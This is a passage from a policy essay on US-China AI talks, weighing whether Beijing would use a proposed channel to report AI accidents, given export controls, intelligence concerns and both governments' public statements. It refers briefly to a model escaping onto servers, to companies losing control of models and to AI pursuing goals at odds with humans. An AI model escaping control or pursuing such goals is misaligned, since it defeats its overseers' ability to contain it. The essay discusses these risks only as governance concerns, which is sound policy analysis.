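Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing mainly fears falling further behind the United States and sees safety talks as a way to get technology. The main evidence is the 2024 meeting in Geneva, where Chinese diplomats complained about chip controls. McGuire adds that Chinese strategists regard arms control as a tool that great powers use to protect their advantages, and that nobody could verify an agreement limiting AI.

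McGuire recommends limiting dialogue to safety while applying "maximum pressure" through export controls. Writing before the May 2026 summit, McGuire estimated that China was eight months behind the United States in AI and that tighter controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. McGuire argued that Beijing would then fear American AI enough to accept real limits on its own AI.

Most of this argument concerns agreements to restrain AI development, and reporting an accident does not restrain development. A report is also easier to verify, since the recipient can check whether the listed servers are running the escaped model. But McGuire's account of Beijing's priorities also applies to accident reports. If Chinese leaders fear falling behind more than they fear an accident, *C* will usually exceed *r* × *L*.

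Maximum pressure has a less obvious effect on reporting, because *C* includes only the extra harm that a report would cause. If Washington tightened its controls regardless of what Beijing disclosed, an admission would not make them worse. Treating each admission as grounds for new restrictions would discourage reporting, so Burnham's argument would harm a channel more than McGuire's. Even so, Chinese officials under heavy pressure would be unlikely to believe that Washington would ignore what they told it.

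Another worry is that Beijing will demand concessions for taking part. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment rejects any "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would relax its controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, and so do MacCarthy and Schonander. Their position held up fairly well in its first test. The American negotiators kept chip controls out of the alert proposal, as Stanciuc reported, and Beijing agreed to a channel the same week. But Beijing could still ask for concessions when the two sides discuss how to run the channel, or when Washington urgently needs an answer.

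Both sides could also use the talks to gather intelligence. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials recommended the talks partly because they would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can also read that recommendation, and they would see such insight as a drawback. Singer would let experts discuss how to organise tests, but not how they get models to reveal sensitive data or what specialised biological knowledge they feed into the models. A similar limit on incident reports would protect secrets without removing the facts needed for containment.

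### What the two governments have said and done

Chinese officials have warned publicly for years about losing control of AI. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations warned that AI could become a "runaway wild horse" and wanted people to be able to press a stop button. In July 2026 Xi called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", in a speech that MIRI quotes. In mid-November 2026 the Communist Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The post cautions that the article does not call for slowing down and may reflect the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

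These statements show that the subject is respectable in Beijing. They are weaker evidence that Beijing would report an accident, because they are easy to make and also support China's campaign for a larger role in AI governance. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, recalled in ChinaTalk that Beijing agreed to discuss AI safety after realising that talking had little downside. Admitting an accident, however, has an obvious downside. Beijing also reacts sharply when Americans describe the danger as a contest between political systems. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) reports that after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did so in September, China's foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

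American statements on AI safety have been mixed. Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because he thinks a slowdown would help China catch up (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). In Shenzhen, he opposed global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day, he said that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". Gewirtz recalls that Vice President JD Vance and other officials openly mocked AI safety early in the administration and took it more seriously only after Anthropic briefed them on Mythos.

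Bessent has moved between the same positions. On 8 September he ruled out a pause, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." In October he said he wanted "safe acceleration". But when Axios asked about executives who feared losing control of their models, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down." He also expected Beijing to agree to a notification process.

These statements do not contradict the American proposal, because a government can want to win the race and still want to hear about accidents. They do suggest that an American report would be politically difficult at home. An administration that promises dominance would find it embarrassing to tell Beijing that an American company had lost control of a model, and opponents would use the admission to demand regulation. The proposal is better evidence of American interest than the speeches, since Washington took some political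 risk by making it. But Washington asked for Chinese reports as well as offering its own, and neither government has yet had to send one.

The unofficial talks have a longer record. Tsinghua University and Brookings have held 14 rounds of Track II dialogue on AI and security since October 2019, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The two sides have also produced three reports on terminology. Xiao Qian writes that experts in both countries have similar concerns. These experts have kept meeting through several bad years in U.S.-China relations, which is good evidence that their own concern is sincere.

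Participants in unofficial (Track II) talks would not decide whether to report an accident. Sullivan values these talks but sees no substitute for contact between governments, though he knows it is slow. The Biden administration needed more than a year of negotiation to get one sentence on nuclear weapons. Sheehan, who supports technical talks, has "very low expectations" that the two governments would call each other as soon as something went wrong. Participants could still make such a call easier by drafting sample reports of past accidents and asking former officials from both countries which details they would have removed.
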